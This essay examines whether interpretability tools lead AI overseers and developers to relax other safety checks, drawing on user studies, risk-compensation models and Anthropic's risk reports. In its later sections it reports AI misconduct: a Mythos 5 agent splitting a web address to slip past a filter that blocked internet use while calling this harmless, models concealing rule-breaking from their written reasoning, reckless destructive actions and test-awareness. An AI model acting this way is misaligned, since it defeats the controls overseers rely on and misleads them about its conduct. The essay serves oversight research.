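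*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that most interfaces for seeing or changing a model's internals are for expert auditors. But the participants in the study that most directly examined whether seeing internals increases trust were lay people.

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) had 80 people write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot, then talk to it for up to ten minutes. Before the conversation, about half saw a diagram that predicted, from the model's activations, how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user). The others saw only definitions of the traits.

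Afterwards, those who had seen the diagram rated their trust in their chatbot at 5.60 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.13 among those who had not (p = 0.042). They felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. This looks like the first half of risk compensation, in which people feel safer.

The result is weaker than it looks because the group that would see the diagram was already somewhat more trusting. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 0.29 standard deviations before anyone saw the diagram and 0.46 after the conversation. The change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). Of the ten comparisons in the paper's table of survey results, only final trust reached significance, and with ten comparisons, one could easily be significant by chance.

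There was also no clear sign that people who had seen the diagram checked their chatbot less, which is the second half of risk compensation. They sent it an average of 8.2 messages, compared with 9.1 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). They revised their instructions about as often as the other group. These are crude measures of checking, since someone can send many messages without testing anything.

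The diagram also gave at least one participant a reason to be suspicious. They had asked for an honest chatbot, but the diagram indicated that honesty was not a priority, and the chatbot then gave false information. People needed some help of this kind, because their predictions were significantly off for 11 of 15 traits, and they tended to expect more honesty and less sycophancy than the activations indicated. Karny and colleagues collected these predictions before showing anyone the diagram, so they couldn't test whether seeing it made people's predictions more accurate.

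### How much does expertise protect?

Kaur's survey offers some support for the idea that experts are more careful. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately, gave the model lower deployment ratings, and were less confident that the model and the explanations were reasonable. Kaur and colleagues call the two relationships between experience and confidence strong, but the correlations are only −0.27 and −0.17, so experience accounts for about 7% and 3% of the variation in confidence.

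Experience and caution were only loosely linked in individual answers. A participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in income in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in the altered charts.

Knowledge of the particular thing being judged may protect people from overtrusting AI tools more than general experience of AI does. The data scientists knew about machine learning but often did not know what the scores on their charts meant. The developers could judge code in languages they knew but deferred to the agent in unfamiliar ones. The physicians who seemed to resist wrong advice about skin diseases also fit this pattern, though that evidence is weak. Auditors of advanced models will often be in the position of the developer who had just learned Go, because they are using new tools to look for behaviour that nobody has described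 before.

Some findings about lay people should carry over to auditors. Lay readers often overlooked a missing step in a model's reasoning, and experts may have similar trouble noticing what a tool leaves out. The participants in Adebayo's larger experiment, many of whom had trained a model, could not find a problem they had not been told to look for. Findings about how easily people accept a persuasive answer are less likely to carry over in full. Most lay participants spent a few minutes on a task that had no consequences for them, whereas an auditor may have weeks, colleagues who will question the conclusion, and a professional reputation to protect.

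Unlike a patient reading about a mole, auditors can also test an explanation by changing something and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes, as Karvonen and colleagues did when they renamed the values in the code. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, costs them about $1 to $2. Auditors would save little by skipping these checks, but an auditor who already finds the tool's explanation convincing may see no need to run one. Nobody has yet measured how often that happens.

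## Could partial interpretability weaken oversight of capable systems overall?

An auditor who skips an experiment may miss a fault in a model. But an AI company usually has other ways to catch it, such as tests of the model's behaviour, monitors that read its outputs and staff who can shut it down. Charbel-Raphaël (2023) warned in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that interpretability could create a "false sense of control". A tool that finds real faults could still weaken oversight overall if it leads overseers to neglect these other safeguards.

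Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Interpretability tools can reveal only some of a model's possible failures.
2. Overseers think the tools reveal more than they do.
3. Overseers therefore cut back their other checks.
4. The failures that slip through as a result outweigh the ones the tools catch.

The evidence for these premises is very uneven.

### What the tools leave out

Barez and colleagues call the first problem partial coverage, and illustrate it with two hypothetical cases. In one, researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and report that they found no circuit for deception, but the circuit may be in the other 70%. In the other, a company trains a model to be safer, and its safety team then inspects the 1,000 features in the model's activations that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour. The team finds none that contributes to deception and concludes that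 the model is safer. But features with harmless-sounding labels, which the team didn't inspect, could also contribute to deception.

The search in the first case still provides some evidence that the model has no deception circuit. Suppose the researchers thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of one, that it was equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and that they would recognise it if they saw it. Finding nothing in 30% of the computations lowers the chance to 0.07 / 0.97, or about 7%. To lower it to 1%, they would have to examine about 91% of the computations.

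The second case is harder to quantify. Oversight depends on how many of a model's possible failures a tool covers, rather than on the share of features a team has inspected, and nobody can measure that coverage directly because nobody has a complete list of the failures. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) reports that Anthropic, the AI company Amodei runs, had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. A thousand features are a tiny fraction of that, but a well-chosen thousand might be plenty if a few features drive most dangerous behaviour.

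Inspecting more features would still leave gaps in overseers' understanding of a model. Barez and colleagues note that many tools study a simplified stand-in for the model, which can produce the same outputs through a different process. A model may also have a backup for a circuit that researchers have removed. Even careful work can be incomplete. One group published an account of how networks learn one type of mathematical operation, a second argued that it was incomplete, and a third found gaps in both accounts.

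In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that any explanation simpler than a complex model must leave something out, because an explanation that captured everything the model computes would be just as complex. They conclude that experts should concentrate on verifying outputs. Their argument is aimed at explanations meant to win users' trust. It has less force against tools used to find faults, since an incomplete explanation can still reveal a fault.

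A sufficiently capable model might also mislead the tools, in which case a reassuring result would be worth least when the danger was greatest.

Other checks have gaps too. Barez and colleagues describe research on models whose deceptive behaviour stayed hidden in standard tests but was detectable in their activations. An interpretability tool with low coverage may therefore still catch failures that other checks would miss. Its coverage is still partial, however, as even Amodei, one of interpretability's strongest advocates, accepts.

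### Who overestimates the tools?

Charbel-Raphaël reports that after five hours studying the inner workings of small language models, he felt he understood much more than he did. One anecdote proves little, but the data scientists in Kaur's study similarly overrated their understanding.

The venture-capital firm a16z wrote to the UK parliament that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", meaning the difficulty of seeing how AI models work. A letter to President Biden repeated the claim. John Carmack, a programmer who signed it, later admitted that the claim was false and said he had not proofread the letter.

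In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) blamed such misconceptions partly on how Anthropic promoted its interpretability research. He had made ten predictions about the company's next paper on sparse autoencoders, the tools that extract features, and judged that only the three least demanding came true. The paper offered striking examples but did not show that the method could compete with others at finding and removing harmful behaviour. Casper wondered whether the research was becoming "safety washing", the use of safety work to improve a company's image.

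Commenters replied that a16z was responsible for the false claim, since Anthropic's researchers had acknowledged that interpretability was far from solved. Casper called this basically fair, but thought sweeping statements in the research had contributed to the confusion. The episode shows that people overstated interpretability to governments, but not that any official believed them or relaxed a safeguard as a result.

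Laws that require explanations could also weaken oversight. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) argues that such laws could become a "box-ticking" exercise if governments ignore how often explanations are wrong or incomplete. This prediction is based on an analysis of laws and policies, not on evidence of how regulators behave.

Specialists now seem less likely to make this mistake, since many of them publish warnings about their own tools. The risk is probably greater among executives, board members and officials, who see the specialists' conclusions but not the work behind them. A team might report that it found no deception circuit among the 10% of components that scored highest for influence on the output, and the board could hear only "no deception found". Barez and colleagues recommend that every report state what share of the model the team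 examined and with which tools, which would make such omissions harder to excuse.

### Do overseers drop their other checks?

No published study has tested whether an organisation cuts back its other checks after adopting an interpretability tool. The closest evidence comes from *AuditBench*, in which an agent asked fewer questions once it had test summaries to read.

Oversight could also suffer just as much without risk compensation, if a company moved resources from other checks to interpretability without feeling any safer. Barez and colleagues warn that heavy investment in interpretability could take money and staff from safeguards that would help sooner. Charbel-Raphaël made a similar complaint about researchers' time. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an AI safety training programme, were about interpretability. One of its organisers objected in the comments on Charbel-Raphaël's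 post that the projects were meant to teach engineering skills. Student projects are also weak evidence about what AI companies check.

The argument also assumes that overseers are already vigilant. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review evidence that they often are not. People who supervise AI agents have to approve one action after another, and many stop paying close attention. Long use of automation can also erode the skills they need to step in. Critics of interpretability should therefore compare an overseer who has a tool with a typical overseer who has none, rather than with an ideally careful one.

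This reply doesn't show that interpretability tools would help. According to Mitchell and colleagues, agents already produce more reasoning, plans and records than people can follow, and a tool that adds more could make the problem worse. They recommend deliberate interruptions that make people think, rotating staff to protect their attention, and practice that maintains their skills. They also warn of a feedback loop, since developers often train models on people's responses and careless approvals today could shape how later models behave.

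A stronger reply is that interpretability tools can raise alarms. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One copy of a language model turns the target model's activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The descriptions sometimes indicated that Claude believed it was being tested when it had not said so.

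The finding gave the auditors a reason to be more careful. A model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it, so the finding cast doubt on behavioural tests that the auditors might otherwise have trusted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also stayed vigilant by confirming their findings with independent methods.

The example is favourable because the people who built the tool also selected the cases. Other users might be less careful with the tool's descriptions, which are easy to read but can be wrong because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful text. Even an overseer who investigates every alarm may relax whenever the tool finds nothing, and a tool with low coverage will often find nothing in a faulty model.

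### How much relaxation would cancel the benefit?

Suppose a company's other checks catch a share *d* of a model's failures (this *d* has nothing to do with the d′ of signal detection theory). The company adds an interpretability tool that independently catches a share *t*. A failure now gets through only if both miss it, so the share caught is

1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *t*)

If the other checks catch 80% of failures and the tool catches 30%, together they catch 1 − 0.2 × 0.7, or 86%. With the tool, overseers should therefore catch 6 more failures per hundred.

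Now suppose the company relaxes and its other checks catch only a share *x*. Oversight is worse than it was without the tool if 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *t*) is less than *d*, which means that

*x* < (*d* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

With these figures, the break-even point is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%. If the other checks slip from 80% to 75%, the company still catches 82.5% of failures and loses about 58% of the tool's benefit. If they slip to 60%, it catches only 72% and would have been better off without the tool.

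The table shows how far the other checks can fall before oversight gets worse.

| Other checks catch at first | Break-even if the tool catches 10% | Break-even if the tool catches 30% | Break-even if the tool catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 29% | 0% |
| 80% | 78% | 71% | 50% |
| 95% | 94% | 93% | 88% |

An interpretability tool is most likely to weaken oversight overall at companies whose other checks are already good. If those checks catch 95% of failures, a drop of just over 2 percentage points in that rate cancels the benefit of a tool that catches 30%. If they catch only half, it takes a drop of 21 points. So if Mitchell and colleagues are right that many overseers are already inattentive, a tool is less likely to weaken oversight overall.

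A decline in oversight large enough to matter could be hard to notice. A company would need to plant nearly 400 failures in reviews that use the interpretability tool, and as many in reviews that don't, to tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 71%. By comparison, *AuditBench* has only 56 models.

The totals can also hide a change in which failures get through. For any kind of failure that the tool cannot detect, *t* is zero, the break-even point is *d*, and any relaxation is a net loss. Suppose the tool catches half of the failures in a group of 60 and none in a group of 40, so that it still catches 30% overall. The table shows how many failures in each group the company catches on average.

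| | Visible to the tool (60) | Invisible to the tool (40) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool, other checks at 80% | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Tool, other checks still at 80% | 54 | 32 | 86 |
| Tool, other checks at 71.4% | 51.4 | 28.6 | 80 |
| Tool, other checks at 70% for visible failures and 90% for invisible ones | 51 | 36 | 87 |

In the third row, the company catches as many failures as it did without the tool but misses more of the failures that the tool can't reveal. If each of these did three times as much harm as one the tool can reveal, the break-even point would rise from 71% to 76%.

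In the last row, the company checks less for failures that the tool can reveal and more for the rest, and it does better than if it had changed nothing. But it has to know which failures the tool can't reveal. A company that overestimates the tool's coverage would move effort away from failures that only its other checks could catch.

All of this assumes that the tool is as likely to catch a failure that the other checks miss as one that they catch. If the other checks would have caught 28 of the 30 failures it catches, the tool adds only 2 per hundred and the company has very little room to relax. If they would have missed half of the 30, it adds 15.

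The other checks may also get worse for reasons unrelated to the tool. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's researchers are increasingly worried about relying on a model's outputs and written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Suppose this lowers the share of failures that the other checks catch from 80% to 70%. With the tool, the company catches 79%, slightly less than it used to. Someone who looked only at the totals might blame the tool, but without it the company would catch 70%.

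### How far to rely on interpretability

Amodei makes the strongest case for interpretability. He calls it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how very powerful AI systems work, and hopes for a kind of brain scan that would reveal most of a model's problems, including a tendency to deceive. In 2025 he expected this within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wants such scans to be used alongside other methods. The break-even formula supports this, because even a tool that caught half of all failures would make oversight worse if the other checks went from catching 80% of failures to catching less than 60%.

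In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël doubted that interpretability was worth the effort. He argued that other methods could usually do the same job better and that the research might be harmful overall. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that the uses of a scientific breakthrough are very hard to imagine in advance. That uncertainty is a good reason to fund research, but not to rely on its results before the breakthrough comes. Charbel-Raphaël later wrote that progress with sparse autoencoders and related techniques had made him more optimistic, though he stood by his view of the field's priorities.

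Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, once believed that it was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he says he now thinks that, unless there is a major breakthrough, neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour will be highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people. He recommends combining imperfect methods, and values interpretability because it tends to fail in different cases from the others.

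Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Reaching a comparable standard by adding methods would be difficult. If a company's other checks catch 80% of failures, it would need 15 independent tools that each catch 30% to bring the total to 99.9%. But tools that examine the same activations would probably miss many of the same failures.

One reader, commenting on Nanda's post, worries more about interpretability succeeding than failing. The reader argues that even if it worked 99.999% of the time, people would hand over parts of oversight in ways that let other problems through. Under the formula, this could happen if the 99.999% applied only to the kinds of failure the tool was designed to find, because people who trusted it completely would be unprotected against the rest. The other checks would hardly matter if the 99.999% applied to every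 kind of failure.

Since then, interpretability teams have become less ambitious but see a more urgent need for their tools. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working directly on practical safety problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand models fully, but now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It helps to investigate incidents in which models misbehaved, and is developing monitors that read activations.

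Some of the simplest tools may be the most practical. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". But someone has to decide what information each probe should detect in a model's activations, so a set of probes can work very well on its chosen targets and still miss failures that its designers did not anticipate.

Lindsey's account also weakens one of Nanda's 2025 claims, that reading models' written reasoning was probably a better first choice than interpretability. Anthropic has found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If this trend continues, companies will have to rely more on tools that read activations, and overestimating what those tools can detect will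 become more dangerous.

Amodei, Nanda and Barez's team all want interpretability to supplement other methods, but it can do so only if the other methods keep working when the tools find nothing. A company could protect those methods by having one team finish testing a model's behaviour and record its verdict before it sees the interpretability results. The team could then run a second round of tests to follow up anything the tools found. This would take longer, but reassuring interpretability results could not influence the first verdict.

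## Would developers deploy riskier systems because they can see inside them?

An AI company could keep all its checks and still become less safe if confidence in its interpretability tools led it to release a more dangerous system. In Peltzman's theory, drivers similarly respond to seat belts by driving faster. In 2024, the economist Philip Trammell built a simple model of how strongly an AI developer might respond.

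### A developer chooses how far to go

In Trammell's model, people outside the company do an amount of safety work, *S*. The developer then chooses *C*, which represents how capable its system is and how widely the system is deployed. The chance of survival, meaning that the system causes no catastrophe, is e^(−*C*/*S*), so it falls as *C* increases and rises as *S* increases.

A catastrophe is worth zero to the developer, and survival is worth *C* + *k*. Here *k* is the value of life without the system, compared with the catastrophe. The developer therefore maximises

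e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

A small increase in *C* raises the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the first at a rate of 1/*S*. The developer stops where the two rates are equal, which gives

*C* = *S* − *k*

and a chance of survival of e^−(1 − *k*/*S*). If *S* is no greater than *k*, the developer deploys nothing dangerous and survival is certain.

Suppose *k* is 1 and *S* is 2. The developer chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. Safety researchers then double *S* to 4. If the developer left capability at 1, survival would rise to 78%. Instead, the developer raises capability to 3, and survival falls to 47%. The added capability offsets about 178% of the potential gain in survival, so survival would have been more likely without the extra safety work.

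The developer's choice makes sense by its own standards. Its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89 because it values the extra capability more than the safety it gives up. People who care more about survival than the developer does are worse off.

Trammell points out, for example, that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, so fewer would crash than do today.

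### How much depends on the assumptions?

The direction of the effect depends on *k*. If the developer thinks life without AI is as bad as the catastrophe, *k* is zero and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work people do. If the developer thinks life without AI is even worse, *k* is negative and safety work raises the chance of survival. Trammell considers a positive *k* more typical.

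The result also depends on the formula for survival. The original formula implies that doubling *S* lets the developer double *C* at the same risk, so safety work reduces the risk per unit of capability. In a reply to a reader, Trammell tried a different formula, 1 − *C*²/*S*. With *k* at 1, survival still falls when *S* doubles from 2 to 4, but only from 85% to 81%, a much smaller drop than under the original formula.

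The model also has no limit on how much the developer can gain from more capability. A real company eventually reaches a point where a more capable or more widely deployed system would cost more than it earned, so the table adds a cap of 3 on *C*.

| Safety work (*S*) | Capability, no cap | Survival, no cap | Capability, capped at 3 | Survival, capped at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
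| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 5 | 43% | 3 | 61% |
| 12 | 11 | 40% | 3 | 78% |

Once the developer reaches the cap, it can no longer offset further safety work by taking more risk, so that work raises the chance of survival. But *S* has to triple from 2 to 6 just to bring that chance back to 61%. Trammell doubts that real limits are this abrupt, and expects developers to keep compensating a little even near the limit.

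The model overstates compensation by assuming that the developer responds at once. A real company might take months or years, during which the safety work would help. The model also leaves out the developer's own safety work, which a real company might reduce when outsiders do more, so compensation could be stronger than the model shows. These assumptions make the model more useful for showing that an offset above 100% is possible than for predicting one. Trammell himself thinks the offset is usually partial.

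### Three effects that interpretability could have

An interpretability tool could make a system safer, only make it seem safer, or measure how dangerous it is. The table shows the effect of each in Trammell's model, with *k* at 1 and no cap.

| Situation | True *S* | *S* the developer believes in | Capability | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 2 | 2 | 1 | 61% |
| Tool makes the system safer | 4 | 4 | 3 | 47% |
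| Tool only makes it seem safer | 2 | 4 | 3 | 22% |
| Overconfident developer, after an accurate measurement | 2 | 2 | 1 | 61% |
| Overcautious developer, before an accurate measurement | 4 | 2 | 1 | 78% |
| Overcautious developer, after an accurate measurement | 4 | 4 | 3 | 47% |

A tool makes a system safer if engineers use it to find and repair faults. The developer then compensates as it would for any other safety work, and the outcome depends on how close the developer is to the cap.

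False reassurance is much worse. A developer that believes it has twice as much safety as it does gets an expected payoff of 0.89, less than the 1 it would get by deploying nothing. A tool with partial coverage could have this effect even if it improved safety somewhat. If it raised *S* from 2 to 3 but the developer believed *S* was 4, the chance of survival would be 37%, compared with 51% if the developer knew the true value.

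Measurement changes what the developer believes about *S* without changing *S* itself. If the developer in the third row learned the true value of *S*, it would cut capability from 3 to 1, and survival would rise from 22% to 61%. But an accurate measurement can also be good news, as the last two rows show, and the developer then takes more risk. Suppose the developer thinks *S* is equally likely to be 2 or 4. Without a measurement, it would choose a capability of about 1.9, and survival would average 51%. A perfect measurement would raise that average only slightly, to 54%.

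Trammell recommends safety work that protects the systems companies would deploy anyway, without making it safer to deploy the ones they were holding back. An interpretability tool that worked only on today's models would fit that description, provided developers knew it would fail on the next generation.

### Are developers holding back?

The first commenter on Trammell's post objected that compensation requires "meaningful restraint". New safety work can tempt a developer to go further only if concern for safety was already holding it back considerably. The commenter saw no such restraint at the time and thought there might never be any. A company already moving as fast as it can cannot speed up in response to safety work, so the work makes its systems safer.

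The same reader thought that even a restrained world might gain from safety research. The greatest danger there would come from the least worried developer, and research that gave everyone a similar picture of the risks would make such outliers rarer. Interpretability could provide that shared picture if rival companies believed each other's findings.

Trammell largely agreed that developers were showing little restraint in 2024, but expected this to change. A developer would have much more reason to hold back a system that could bring enormous benefits but might also cause a catastrophe, and risk compensation could then become strong. He took no firm view on how large the effect would be for AI.

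Anthropic has since shown some restraint. In April 2026, it decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the large increase in the model's capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. *Overview*, a third-party summary of the model's system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model), attributes the decision to the model's hacking ability rather than to any requirement of Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic still used the model widely in its own work.

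That restraint was partly temporary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. Anthropic made the Fable version generally available, with classifiers that block dangerous requests, and gave only vetted users direct access to the less restricted Mythos version.

Trammell's model predicts that better safeguards will be followed by wider deployment, but a careful company would also deploy more widely if its safeguards worked. The safeguards in question were mainly classifiers and access rules, not interpretability tools.

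*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei argued in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. If their companies slow down, Trammell's condition will hold more clearly than it did when he wrote.

### What changes when developers compete?

A developer with rivals has another reason to respond to added safety by deploying more capable systems, because it may otherwise lose to them. Robert Trager and four co-authors modelled this as a choice between safety and performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a case in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and share it with everyone. Companies then deploy more powerful systems to beat their rivals, and may end up taking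 as much risk as before.

Modeling Cooperation's model has a counterpart to Trammell's cap, a performance boundary beyond which further gains are prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety already operate at that boundary, so safety research helps most when developers are reckless. When developers are more careful, a small improvement in safety research may not help, and only a large one is sure to. The model can also produce an offset above 100%, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it depends on restrictive assumptions.

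*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about rival states, similarly concludes that small safety improvements can raise the risk of a shared disaster, while further improvements lower it once a technology is safe enough. The turning point comes sooner between bitter enemies, who are more willing to take risks anyway, but enmity itself never makes the race safer.

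Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how competition could produce a very large offset. Two firms can either race or keep pace with safety research. Only racing risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. In an invented example, profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and 5% if both keep pace. If racing carries a constant 6% annual risk of disaster, the firms do better by keeping pace. If interpretability tools cut that risk to 3% a year, racing becomes more profitable, and the firms would go from no risk to a 26% chance of disaster over ten years.

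Faster safety research has the opposite effect in the same model, because firms that keep pace with it can grow faster. If the tools also raised that growth from 5% to 8% a year, racing would add only 2 points of growth for 3 points of risk, and the firms would again do better by keeping pace with safety research. So it matters whether interpretability only makes racing less dangerous or also lets careful firms grow faster. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms are less able to sustain restraint when they can hide their latest capabilities from each other.

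*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide computing power between performance and safety. A developer that thinks safety takes little computing power sees less need to invest in it, and an impressive interpretability result could create that belief. In the same model, a large subsidy to the more careful developer lets it win while staying safe, but a subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely.

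Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. They also find that, with enough competitors, firms race even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI.

A developer may also relax because somebody else has to check. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it. Suppose they share revenue equally, each unit of safety earns 4, and each company pays the square of the units it adds. Without regulation, both add 1 unit, for a total of 2. If a rule requires the specialist to bring the total to at least 1.8, the general developer does best by adding nothing and the specialist adds 1.8, so the product is less safe than it was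 without the rule. A rule that made only hospitals responsible for explaining AI outputs might have the same effect on the companies that supply the models.

These results come from mathematical models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little behavioural evidence that rivalry encourages risk. Participants who were behind in a simulated race chose unsafe development more often, but the experiment was not about interpretability. The models also assume that developers deliberately trade safety against performance. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* cautions that developers do not necessarily choose safety measures by weighing benefits against drawbacks.

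### How interpretability enters release decisions

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which publishes long risk assessments. The clearest case of interpretability reassuring a developer is in its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which assesses Mythos Preview. Anthropic argued that its earlier models probably had no dangerous hidden goals, since people had used them heavily without seeing warning signs. It added that it was "further reassured" by a limited amount of interpretability work on recent models.

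This was a small part of a much larger case. Anthropic separately estimated how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed. For the first, it drew on an alignment audit, trial use inside the company, checks of the training data and tests of whether the model could hide its abilities. For the second, it examined its monitoring and security. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes.

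In a sabotage risk report published in February 2026, Anthropic also used interpretability as supporting evidence. The company argued that a model could not undermine its alignment assessment, citing exploratory interpretability alongside evidence about the model's unreliability on complex tasks, awareness of being tested, ability to commit sabotage, and faithfulness in its written reasoning.

Interpretability has also given developers reasons for concern. *Section 4a*, another third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that the model's internals regularly showed signs of concealment while it broke rules, even when none appeared in its written reasoning. Anthropic also added a check before staff could use the model in agentic tools, a 24-hour period of alignment testing in which its interpretability team took part.

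In June, Anthropic reported a similar concern about the next model, Mythos 5. It wrote that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic released it anyway. In behavioural tests, Mythos 5 had done about as well as Opus 4.8 but slightly worse than Mythos Preview. A tool that measures danger makes a developer more cautious only if the developer acts on the result, and a release decision doesn't by itself show how much a warning influenced it.

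凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's August risk report, describes a Mythos 5 agent that had been told not to use the internet. After a filter blocked its first attempt, the agent split the web address into pieces to get past it. In its reasoning log, it called this harmless, but a tool that turns activations into text indicated that it was deliberately looking for a way around the restriction.

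In the same month, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so interpretability does not seem to be the main reason.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 makes its argument in eight claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, explains that many of the other claims depend on this one. If a model cannot hide its misbehaviour, then observing none is good evidence that the model is safe. Interpretability could be especially influential here because it might reveal intentions that a model leaves out of its text, but overrating an interpretability tool could weaken several claims at once.

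Outsiders have checked some of this work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument on behalf of the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though the reviewers state that it required no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. In November, METR (2026) published its own tests of Mythos 5.2, but those concerned the model's ability to do AI research.

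Neither review shows how much weight the interpretability findings carried. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) describes analysis of the model's internals as one of many items, including trial use, an automated behavioural audit and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. He tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is low, but thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by "vibes". If he is right, even Anthropic might struggle to say what it would have decided without interpretability.

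### Charts that hide a biased model

A company can also use interpretability to satisfy its reviewers without changing what its model does. In a 2026 article for the Wharton School, Huang and Hooker call this "interpretability arbitrage". They studied partial dependence plots of models that predict insurance claims. These charts show how a model's average prediction changes with one characteristic, such as a driver's age.

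The tool draws the chart by giving every customer the same age, averaging the model's predictions, and repeating this for other ages. This creates some combinations that hardly exist, such as a young driver with decades of experience. A developer can alter the model's predictions only for those combinations.

Suppose half of an insurer's customers are young and inexperienced and pay $1,000, and half are old and experienced and pay $600. If the model sets prices by age alone, the chart shows $1,000 for young drivers and $600 for old ones. The developer then changes the model to charge $600 to young drivers with long experience and $1,000 to old drivers with no experience. The insurer has no such customers, but the chart includes them in its averages and shows $800 at both ages. Age appears to make no difference, although every real customer pays the same as before.

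Huang and Hooker demonstrated this with a model they deliberately altered. They warn that boards and regulators may approve such charts while biased decisions continue, but they name no firm where this has happened and give no figures on how common it is. Their work is evidence that the reassurance can be false, but it doesn't show that reviewers have stopped making other checks. They advise leaders to compare the model's actual outputs for real groups of customers, which would expose the invented insurer immediately.

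### Has anyone dropped a safeguard because of interpretability?

None of these accounts shows a developer removing a safeguard, skipping a test or releasing a riskier model because of an interpretability finding. Anthropic's published reasons for changing its safeguards do not concern such findings. For example, it let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code at every access level, as Opus 5 already could, and adjusted its classifiers to block fewer harmless requests. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for it than it eventually wants.

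The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Developers write most of these documents themselves, and a company that decided against an extra test because its interpretability results looked good might never mention the test.
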